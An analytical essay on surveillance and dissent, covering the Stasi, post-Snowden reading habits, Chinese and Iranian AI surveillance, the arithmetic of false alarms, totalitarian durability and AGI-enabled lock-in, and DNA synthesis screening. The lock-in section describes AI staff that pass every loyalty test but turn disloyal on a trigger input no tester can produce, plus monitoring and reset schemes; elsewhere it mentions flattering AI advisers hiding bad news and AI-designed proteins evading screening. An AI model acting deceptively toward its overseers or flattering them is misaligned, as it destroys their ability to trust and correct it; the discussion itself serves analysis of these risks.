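The effects of surveillance can outlast the government that carried it out. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more informers in some areas than in others. To separate the effect of spying from other local differences, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared places on either side of administrative borders, where people lived in similar conditions but the density of spies differed. They also used features of the Stasi's administration that affected the number of spies.

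After German reunification, people in areas where the Stasi had had more spies trusted both other people and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The Stasi no longer existed, so people were not responding to a current threat. Low trust makes refusal harder, because strikers have to believe that their colleagues will also strike. Lower self-employment may matter too, since employees can be dismissed for protesting, a risk the self-employed don't face.

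Cameras may not do the same damage. The Stasi was so destructive partly because an informer could be a friend, whereas a person who learns that a camera recorded a conversation has less reason to distrust the other person in it. But AI may bring back something like the informer. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that spend months gaining people's trust and then join the private chat groups in which protesters organise. Ball says the technology for this already exists. If people suspected that any new member of a group might be a police program, they could find it as hard to organise with strangers as East Germans did.

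### Reading less after Snowden

Surveillance can also affect people whom no government has threatened. Penney studied whether people became less willing to read about terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's programmes in June 2013. Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". People viewed these articles more than 81 million times over 32 months.

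Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent after the revelations, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney then allowed for existing trends and removed the article on Hamas, whose readership had surged during fighting in Gaza in 2012 and 2014. In this analysis, views fell by just under 25 per cent immediately after the revelations. But traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 per cent that month, so fear of surveillance could explain only about 10 percentage points of the drop.

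Penney also compared the terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. Views of the terrorism articles fell by about a quarter. Views of the security articles fell by 19 per cent in one analysis and 7 per cent in another that corrected for similarities between neighbouring months, so the drop for the terrorism articles was 7 to 18 percentage points larger.

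The evidence for a long-term drop is much weaker than the evidence for a short-term one. Without the Hamas article, monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 each month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 each month afterwards. With it included, the trend did not change significantly. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) nevertheless describes the drop as both short-term and long-term.

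The NSA had been collecting data for years before June 2013, but people changed what they read only after they found out. A government therefore has a reason to reveal its surveillance if it wants to discourage critics, and to hide it if it wants to catch them.

The Wikipedia result helps in judging Schneier and Penney's argument that fear of surveillance can stop people from experimenting with forbidden practices, although reading an encyclopaedia is not dissent and readers lose little by avoiding an article. If only one reader in ten stays away, the other nine still learn about the subject, and a forbidden practice could survive a similar loss. But the American government was not punishing people for reading Wikipedia, and fear of prison might deter far more people than vague unease did.

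### Red codes, blank paper and hijab cameras

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the most forceful case that AI will not give rulers complete control, drawing on recent failures in China and Iran.

During the Covid pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code on their phones. A red code could stop someone from travelling or leaving home. The system sometimes assigned red codes by mistake, and people had no workable way to appeal. In 2022 customers of rural banks in Henan province tried to withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

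This was preemptive intervention, since officials tried to keep people from gathering just by changing a colour on a screen. It did not completely work, because depositors still protested in July, and the protest ended in violence. The public also learned from the episode that officials could use a health measure for political purposes.

In October 2022, banners attacking China's "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. The next month, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any words the police could object to. Surveillance did not stop these White Paper protests from spreading. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid rules, though it also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

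Anastasopoulos and Lian blame the protests partly on years of arbitrary restrictions and call the sudden reversal "threshold whiplash". The protests may have helped change an important policy, but it is hard to say how much, because the economy was also under strain and officials were struggling to maintain the lockdowns. They did not weaken the party's hold on power, and the protesters whom police later identified have good reason to hesitate before joining another protest.

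Iran's experience was far worse. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution, in all 31 provinces. The government put down the uprising with live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

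The Iranian cameras did not prevent an uprising, but their purpose was to enforce a dress code. Their failure is weaker evidence about a system that reads private messages to find organisers. Protests that surveillance prevents are also much harder to see than those it fails to stop, so three prominent failures cannot show how often it fails. Beraja and colleagues' study is better suited to that question because it estimates how much unrest would have occurred with less facial recognition.

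Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe Nikolay Glukhin's court challenge to surveillance. Moscow's metro cameras identified him after he demonstrated alone in 2019, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his right to privacy. Russia had left the court's jurisdiction the year before, so it could ignore the ruling. The ruling may still protect people in countries that accept the court's authority.

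### Ninety-nine hits and ten thousand false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian think prediction also has a mathematical limit. A system that gives everyone a risk score needs a cutoff above which the police take an interest. If officials raise the cutoff, they miss more real opponents, but if they lower it, they catch more innocent people, whose treatment may turn them and their families against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

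False alarms are a bigger problem when opponents are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a population of a million are planning something the government wants to stop. A test that is right 99 per cent of the time finds 99 of them, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999 people. Only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is involved in the plan.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI cannot solve this problem, because no amount of processing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. This is true only if the accuracy stays the same. A test that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would find practically all of the 100 and produce only about 100 false alarms. The police could also run a second check on everybody the first one flagged:

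| Method | Real threats found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check, 99 per cent accurate | 99 | 9,999 |
| Two independent checks | 98 | 100 |
| Two checks, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 1,090 |
| Three independent checks | 97 | 1 |

Two independent checks would make the list about half right, and a third would make it almost entirely right. But real checks are often wrong about the same people. If a dissident's cousin visits every Sunday and calls twice a week, both the location data and the phone records will make the cousin look like an accomplice. As the third row shows, even a modest overlap in errors leaves about eleven false alarms for every real threat.

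The police also don't have to test the whole population. Suppose they examine 1,000 friends and relatives of known activists, of whom 50 are planning a protest. The original test would then find about 50 organisers and produce only about 10 false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better on people the state already suspects. Movements with known leaders are therefore vulnerable, but a movement of strangers who all dislike the same policy, such as the White Paper protests, is much harder to find in advance.

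Long lists of suspects used to be a problem because somebody had to check them. Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for *The Guardian*, writes that the National Security Agency collected far more data than it could analyse. After spending billions of dollars, the agency could point to little except finding a single $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Ball argues that language models remove this limit on analysis because they can combine and analyse the data as it arrives.

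Human analysts might be able to handle the workload without AI. If an analyst spent a day on each of the 10,098 people flagged by the single check, 45 analysts could finish the list in a year. If the system ran every week and flagged as many new people each time, the work would take about 2,300 analysts. For comparison, East Germany had roughly 10,000 informers for every million people.

### What happens to the innocent people on the list?

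A government can also decide not to check the list. How willing it is to do that will depend on what it does to the people it flags. Imprisoning 10,098 people out of a million would leave many families with a grievance. Blocking their train tickets on the day of a planned march would annoy them, but most might blame the railway. A government that cares only about survival can tolerate punishing the wrong people, just as a leader purging officials can.

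Tolerating mistakes can still be dangerous for a government. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people who see the system punish the innocent learn that obedience does not keep them safe. If someone may get a red code whether or not they protest, the code gives them less reason to stay at home. They also think that governments exaggerate what their systems can do so that people censor themselves, and that this "panopticon bluff" collapses once people see the system make mistakes. China's experience in 2022 is consistent with this but is weak evidence, because most people who were angry about lockdowns objected to the rules themselves, which would have been just as harsh if every health code had been accurate.

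### Can opponents stay ahead of the system?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the calibration dilemma also persists because people adapt. They wear masks, use coded language, leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats, and a model trained on earlier behaviour misses them. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and activists in Russia tried face paint.

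This argument is stronger than the one about rare events because it can still hold as technology improves. An opponent who learns what the system detects can evade it, however accurate it was before. Activists who adapt by communicating only in person are hard to monitor, but they will struggle to bring ten thousand strangers to a square. Without phones, they lose the advantage that Martin thought telephones gave resisters. So a government that cannot read its opponents' messages may still succeed if it makes them afraid to send any.

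Local officials adapt as well. Beijing judges them partly by how much unrest occurs in their areas, so they have a reason to hide it. When Beijing calls for vigilance, they may instead exaggerate threats to look diligent. Companies that sell surveillance systems may overstate how reliable they are. A model trained on such data will give the leadership false information that looks precise.

A central government could check local officials' reports against its own sensors, which would make it harder for them to lie. The government would have more trouble learning what people think when they are afraid to say it, the problem Kuran saw in communist Europe.

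### Small protests and mass uprisings

The evidence that surveillance suppresses dissent mostly concerns small and local acts, such as a petitioner's trip to Beijing or a protest in one prefecture. But if the police prevent one protest, they may also prevent later ones that nobody has planned yet. In China, places with more unrest in one quarter of the year tended to have more in the next, with a correlation of 0.30. Lasting grievances may explain part of this, but protesters also meet one another and learn how to organise.

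Preventing small protests might instead lead to larger ones later. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments learn about their mistakes from open protest, and that rulers who suppress it can no longer notice broad changes in opinion. China kept its lockdowns until people in many cities were angry about them at once. By then, too many people were ready to act first for the police to stop them all, as in Granovetter's square after a large shock.

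Once a large crowd has gathered, police can use facial recognition to identify the people in it, but not to make them go home. The outcome then depends heavily on whether armed men will attack. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, even though the Stasi had spent decades collecting files on East Germans. The security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In January 2026, by contrast, Iran's government found enough people willing to shoot protesters.

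These cases suggest that a government facing a mass uprising still needs soldiers and police to cooperate, even if it has surveillance. Surveillance might help a ruler secure that cooperation by identifying in advance the officers who would refuse to fire. The studies of China, East Germany and Wikipedia did not measure this, because they looked at how surveillance affects the public.

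## How long could such an arrangement last?

The Soviet Communist Party kept power through famine, mass executions and a German invasion, then lost it six years after choosing a reformer as its leader. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan treats this order of events as strong evidence about how totalitarian governments end. (A totalitarian government tries to remake how people live and think, as well as to stay in power.) He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and that reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. New leaders could have kept the old system going, but they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to it.

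### Successors who lose faith

After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. By 1985 the party was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew into much larger changes. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power after Mao's death in 1976 and in effect returned farming to private hands.

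Caplan thinks these successors moderated the system mainly because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel and notice this. A government can prevent such moderation by cutting its country off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from the rest of the world, and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. It would disappear if every country were totalitarian, because a world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

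Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. The estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never falls, and 25 per cent if that number falls to one. Caplan admits that these numbers involve guesswork. There have been few totalitarian governments to learn from, and the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation because each country's fall affected the others.

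Caplan also doubts that better surveillance alone would have made these governments last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it hardly needed to catch more of them. The danger came from officials who hid their doubts until they reached the top. Caplan suggests that brain scans or genetic tests might one day find such people. AI could find some of them much sooner by searching officials' private messages. However, Gorbachev may not have known in 1985 where his reforms would lead, and if he didn't, a search of his messages at the time could not have revealed it.

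### Would ending old age keep dictators in power?

If successors are the problem, a leader who never aged might make the arrangement last longer, but estimates of how much longer differ. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast (2018), Caplan gives an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his life-extension programme had worked. The researcher Anders Sandberg disagreed on the podcast, estimating from records of political leaders that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule, which lasted about 12 years in those records. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most lose power to the ambitious people around them.

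Even when a dictator dies in office, the regime usually survives. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases the regime was still intact through the following year, compared with 43 per cent when the leader left in some other way, such as a coup or civil war. These figures count against expecting a dictator's death to bring freedom, but they don't refute Caplan. Stalin's party outlived him by 38 years, but his death still mattered a great deal to the prisoners whom Khrushchev released.

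Sandberg's figure assumes that dictators still face the same other dangers as in the past. Suppose that each year a dictator has a 6 per cent chance of losing power to rivals and a 2 per cent chance of losing it to old age. The dictator rules for 12.5 years on average, or 16.7 years if ageing ends, a gain of about four years. If a monitoring system cuts the risk from rivals to 0.1 per cent, the average rises to about 48 years with ageing and 1,000 years without it. Ending ageing could therefore prolong a dictator's rule far more in a country that had already stopped coups and revolts.

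Dictators may already be getting harder to remove. Nyrup, a researcher at the University of Oslo, finds that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Dictators may have become better at holding on to power, or they may be living longer.

### How AGI could remove the causes of change

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed argument that a future institution could avoid collapsing as past ones have. Finnveden and colleagues identify four things that have made governments unstable, and argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove each of them.

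| Cause of instability | Example | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century | One institution dominates the world |
| Ageing and death | Khrushchev succeeded Stalin | Medicine ends ageing, or AI systems that do not age take over |
| New technology and social change | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Nothing important remains to invent, or the dominant group is too far ahead for an invention to help its rivals |
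| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or decline to stop one | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials |

To last, an institution would first have to preserve its original purpose. A written constitution doesn't cover questions its drafters never considered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, either copies of human minds or AI systems that have closely studied the founders' wishes. When a new question arose, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, about the American constitution.

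Computers can store such a mind almost perfectly. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of damage over some period. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the result is wrong about one time in 3,400, and with five copies about one time in 100,000. Better methods achieve the same reliability with less storage. This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside, so the institution would have to keep copies in many parts of the world.

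Perfect storage does not guarantee stable values. An AI system has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies:

- The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and block any dangerous action.
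- Many systems with slightly different experiences could judge the same question and take a majority vote.

Voting among the systems removes random changes in their values, just as extra copies remove random errors in storage, but it does not help if one argument persuades every system in the same way. For that case, Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving fresh copies a summary of what the others now want and asking whether they object. If the fresh copies could not agree, a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from the argument. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, technology and every other kind of change.

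The institution would also need loyal AI staff, which it could test by simulating crises in which they had a chance to betray it. A clever system might behave well in every test and turn disloyal only when it saw an input the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system whenever it meets such an input and inspecting its internal computations for disloyal intentions. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote large resources to the problem could make its systems transparent enough for this inspection.

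Loyal AI systems could then watch everyone else. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that probably matched the computing power of a human brain. A full-time AI watcher for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produced. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years, the annual cost would still exceed the world's 2022 output at the slowest rate, but would be about 2 per cent of that output at the fastest. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to need far less surveillance than this.

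### What would have to be true

The argument depends on two large assumptions. One is that people learn to align AI systems, or reliably give them the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods. They add that a failure to align AI would probably not bring back ordinary politics, since misaligned systems might rule instead.

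The other assumption is that a single institution has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. MacAskill thinks this may be stronger than necessary. Two countries could sign a treaty and build their armies and police out of AI systems that enforce it. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that each country could hold its territory indefinitely. Caplan's point about the influence of foreign examples would then apply less than it did in the Soviet Union, because AI officials would not lose faith after a trip abroad, though the people at the top still might.

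Finnveden and colleagues consider their claims about storing information and defeating rivals solid. They are less sure about aligning AI systems and preventing their values from drifting, because they cannot show they have ruled out every cause of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could choose to stagnate. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

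Finnveden and colleagues estimate what someone could build, but make no comparable estimate of whether anyone will. Their conclusion also depends on every step of the argument holding. If AI systems drifted in ways that their supervisors shared and could not see, even flawless storage would only preserve a record of the institution's former goals, without keeping the institution committed to them.

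Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Ord estimates the risk that one will permanently destroy humanity's prospects at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate held for a million years, the chance of avoiding such a disaster would be about 37 per cent. But asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that kills crops, and AI systems running on nuclear power would not need crops. Finnveden and colleagues worry more about computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if one institution ran everything.

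### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A government would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will last another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to never fall back.

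Whether the arrangement lasts depends on how quickly its leaders' risk of losing power falls. Suppose that risk is 20 per cent over the first ten years, or about 2.2 per cent a year. If those ten years are the first of ten periods, each twice as long as the one before, the periods add up to 10,230 years.

| What happens to the risk | Yearly risk in the tenth period | Chance of lasting 10,230 years |
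|---|---|---|
| It stays the same every year | 2.2 per cent | Practically zero |
| It stays at 20 per cent for each period | About 1 in 23,000 | 11 per cent |
| It halves with each period | About 1 in 13 million | 65 per cent |

In the middle row, the leaders have an 80 per cent chance of surviving each period, and so about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten. They will almost certainly lose power eventually, even though they have become more than 500 times safer in any given year. In the bottom row, the chances of failure are 20 per cent, 10 per cent, 5 per cent and so on. These never add up to more than 40 per cent, so the chance of ever losing power cannot exceed that. Multiplying the chances of surviving each period gives the leaders about a 65 per cent chance of lasting forever.

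If pₙ is the chance of failure in period n, the chance of surviving the first n periods is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). As long as no single period is certain to end in failure, this product stays above some positive number forever if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … has a finite sum, and shrinks to zero if it does not. Failure can therefore be inevitable even if the risk keeps falling. For example, if the chance of failure is 20 per cent divided by the period number (20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on), the sum grows without limit and the leaders are bound to fail eventually, though they have a 54 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods.

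Permanent rule is therefore very hard to achieve, because any danger that the leaders cannot reduce below some fixed yearly level will eventually end it. Ord's estimate for natural disasters works out to one in a million a year, and in the bottom row of the table, the total risk must fall to one-thirteenth of that by the tenth period. But a government whose only remaining risk was one in a million a year would have an even chance of lasting about 700,000 years, which would hardly differ from forever for the people living under it.

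Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to expect the risk to fall. Leaders could spread the work of securing stability over many years, improve the technology, and put off deciding exactly what to make permanent. AGI might also speed up technological and political change so much that leaders would need unusual stability just to stay in power for their own lifetimes. MacAskill adds that a group might at first secure only its own position and lock in particular laws later. The point of no return could then come unplanned, long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

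The doubling is MacAskill's illustration, and nobody has measured how the risk would change from one period to the next, so the calculation is not a forecast. It also doesn't specify what the leaders want. Jacob Watts, commenting on a later version of the argument in MacAskill (2025), *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that it holds their motives constant. The fourth period alone lasts 80 years, so unless someone has ended ageing, the leaders will have to choose successors, and a successor like Gorbachev could undo the arrangement.

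MacAskill hopes people could use the same process for good ends. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month and use that time to decide whether it needs a longer pause. Or a global convention might write a constitution that lasts only a year, then renegotiate it. Watts objects that a series of temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could itself gradually lead to lock-in. That risk depends on whether people can still refuse each renewal.

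### Does calm store up trouble?

In "The Black Swan of Cairo" (2011), an article about the Arab uprisings, the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth argue that governments which suppress small ups and downs make their countries look calm while hidden risks build up, and that the longer the eventual explosion takes to arrive, the worse it is. In *Risk and Robustness* (2014), an interview with The Global Observatory, Taleb says that avoiding small fires does not avoid big ones. This view conflicts with the argument so far, which has treated every disturbance a government prevents as a gain in stability.

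Taleb warned in a 2007 book that quiet dictatorships such as Syria and Saudi Arabia faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy, with its constant changes of government. Syria is his best example. *The Calm Before the Storm* (Taleb and Treverton, 2015) contrasts it with Lebanon, which had suffered years of civil war and the assassination of a former prime minister. Syria looked much more stable in early 2011, but by 2013 its civil war had killed more than 100,000 people, while Lebanon's death rate from violence was lower than that of Washington, D.C.

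One proposed explanation is that centralisation replaces many small crises with a few large ones. If 100 provinces each have their own government, with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, then on average one collapses each year, and the other 99 can help it and learn from its mistakes. If one government runs all 100 provinces with the same 1 per cent risk, the average damage is unchanged, but about nine decades in ten pass without a collapse. Over a century, there is a 63 per cent chance that all 100 provinces collapse together at least once.

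The historical record gives this theory only partial support. The Assad family lost Syria, but only in December 2024, after more than half a century in power. The Saudi monarchy outlasted them. Lebanon, the theory's example of robustness, suffered a financial collapse in 2019. The theory is also hard to disprove, because anyone can say that a quiet dictatorship that has survived has not collapsed yet.

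The most hopeful reading of Taleb and Blyth is that suppressed people will eventually win. Automation threatens this reading most, because part of the theory depends on human soldiers, many of whom deserted in Syria. Against an army of loyal machines, anger might build for centuries without achieving anything.

Other parts would still apply after automation. Taleb and Treverton say that countries learn from shocks, and that surviving one reveals strengths nobody could otherwise have seen. An institution that prevented every crisis would have no practice in handling one. It could rehearse with simulations, but these would cover only the crises that its designers or AI systems had anticipated. Identical machines may also share flaws, so a thousand copies could all fail on the same day, which would practically never happen if their faults were independent.

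### Rulers who do not hear bad news

Fear also makes totalitarian governments worse at foreseeing trouble. Caplan notes that people under their rule are afraid to report looming disasters because warnings sound like disloyal dissent. These governments can still be very effective once they take a problem seriously. Stalin, for example, built nuclear weapons remarkably fast by putting them ahead of everything else.

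AI advisers need not fear prison, so they could remove much of the problem of advisers hiding bad news from a ruler. An AI adviser trained to please the ruler might still leave out bad news, but a sensible ruler would try to avoid that. If machines did all the essential work, the ruler would have less need to know what the public thought.

The ruler's own judgement is harder to fix. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was planning to invade. Hitler made his own defeat certain by declaring war on the United States. Caplan attributes such blunders partly to the concentration of power, which lets one person's quirks decide the fate of millions. AI forecasts could prevent some mistakes, but MacAskill points out that a dictator need never listen to an opposing view. A ruler could hand decisions to the AI systems, but would then give up much of the power the arrangement was meant to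 protect.

### Do immortal machines keep their values?

The economist Robin Hanson disputes lock-in more directly. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle last forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". He also finds it easy to imagine a world full of competing immortals.

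Human turnover explains much of the drift in organisations. A club's values change when its founders leave and new members want something else, whereas an AI institution could store its founders' minds and consult them. Finnveden and colleagues rely on resets, supervision and testing as well as immortality, so Hanson's examples do not show that their design would fail. But nobody has built an institution like theirs, and the history of organisations supports Hanson.

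Software rot is a more serious difficulty, because it does not depend on people changing their minds. A program that never changes can stop working when the machines and programs around it change. Resetting it restores its original values but also makes it less suited to its new surroundings. The institution must therefore either let its systems keep learning, and risk drift, or stop the world from changing. Stopping change is safe only if no rival is moving ahead, which is Caplan's totalitarian dilemma again. An institution can't easily have both perfect stability and up-to-date competence, and it can safely give up the competence only if it has no rivals.

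Much then depends on whether one power could dominate. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios might lead to this, a "foom" in which a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than the rest of humanity combined, and he considers that unlikely. Caplan also doubted in 2008 that any country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the others. In his later essay, MacAskill relies less on a single system and argues that if AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead for one country or alliance could soon become decisive. That is possible, but the leader would have to stay ahead while its rivals copy, steal or buy the same technology.

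Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so no such arrangement would last forever. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to upset an otherwise locked-in society. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it would not help anyone who lived under the arrangement before aliens arrived.

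MacAskill's book favours institutions strong enough to limit competition between countries, so that humanity has time to reflect before it settles on any values. Hanson's last objection is that such institutions might themselves freeze the world's values, and much faster than competition would. Caplan and Bostrom disagreed about a similar danger. Bostrom suggested in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan accepted that a world government would probably begin as a democracy, but feared that it might later turn totalitarian, with no free countries left as a safety valve.

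## Can catastrophes be prevented while people keep the power to refuse?

Even the free countries that Caplan wants to keep as a safety valve have to stop anyone from releasing a pathogen that could kill millions. It is hard to stop a few such acts almost every time while leaving people able to strike, march, leak documents, disobey orders and emigrate. People should also be able to refuse the system that prevents these acts, by voting it out, challenging it in court or declining to work for it.

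It is hardest to let people refuse the system itself, because an attacker may need only one exemption. If each company that makes DNA could decide whether to check its orders for dangerous genes, an attacker would only have to find one that didn't. People can't each be free to opt out of such a system, but they can keep the power to change or abolish it together.

### Checking orders instead of people

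Biologists who need a gene often send its sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and posts it to them. As ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains, a company that screens orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. This differs from Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon in several ways:

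| | Screening DNA orders | High-tech Panopticon |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes under it | People who order DNA or use machines that make it | Everyone |
| What it collects | Sequences and customers' details | Nearly everything people say and do |
| How a ruler could misuse it | To block research or investigate biologists | To find almost any opponent |
| How an innocent person can avoid it | By not ordering DNA | No practical way |

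Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, tested a free screening system called SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard, although the customers were presumably doing legitimate research. They estimate that the system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide, which 13 specialists could review if each order took one of them an hour. A system that watched 8 billion people and stopped 0.41 per cent of them each day would stop about 33 million.

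On 5 November 2026, the American government made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of research funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science funding will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

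A laboratory can refuse this screening requirement by giving up federal money, but an attacker can avoid it the same way. About 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would extend mandatory screening to the private sector.

Other countries' laws have larger gaps. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that the European Union is considering mandatory screening and expects to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled. China has no national policy, though its largest suppliers say they screen. About 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are Chinese, by ChinaTalk's count.

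Screening is still far from stopping dangerous orders with near certainty. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, meeting both targets exactly would still leave 28 per cent of companies unable to recognise a dangerous order.

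### How checks on DNA become checks on people

Suppliers may need to know more about their customers to close these gaps. For example, an attacker could divide an order among several companies so that none sees all of it. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, suggest detecting this from order patterns, users' credentials, device identifiers and the timing of requests. They want European data-protection law to limit what companies collect and keep, but screening would still shift from monitoring materials towards monitoring biologists. A government could search eight years of customer records for a bioterrorist, and could use the same records to find scientists who had studied something it disliked.

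One option is to limit such a system to acts that almost everyone condemns, as Bostrom's argument does. DNA synthesis screening has unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for a legal requirement to screen, as did Nobel laureates, security experts from both American parties and leaders of DNA companies.

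But large majorities once supported laws against homosexuality. A safer rule would also require that the act could kill a great many people who had not agreed to the risk. Researchers have engineered yeast that makes opioids, and a government might want to add the relevant genes to its list of hazards. Most voters might approve, but the government would then be using a system built to prevent pandemics to enforce drug laws. The American policy covers only sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, but as NTI points out, it is an executive policy, so a later administration can revise it.

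A screening list has to change quickly to stay effective, so nobody can prevent its misuse by fixing it permanently. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from October 2025 in which some proteins redesigned by AI could evade screening software in computer tests. Screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. But anyone who can add a new virus to the list within days can also add something else. A legislature could let scientists add new pathogens but reserve for itself any decision to screen for a different kind of harm.

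### A check that cannot read what it checks

Cryptography can limit misuse even when officials don't want to be limited. With SecureDNA, the supplier's software cuts a DNA order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each piece using a random number. Separate computers called keyservers scramble the pieces again with a secret key. The supplier then removes its own scrambling and sends the pieces to a database of hazards scrambled with the same key. If a piece matches an entry in the database, the order contains a hazard.

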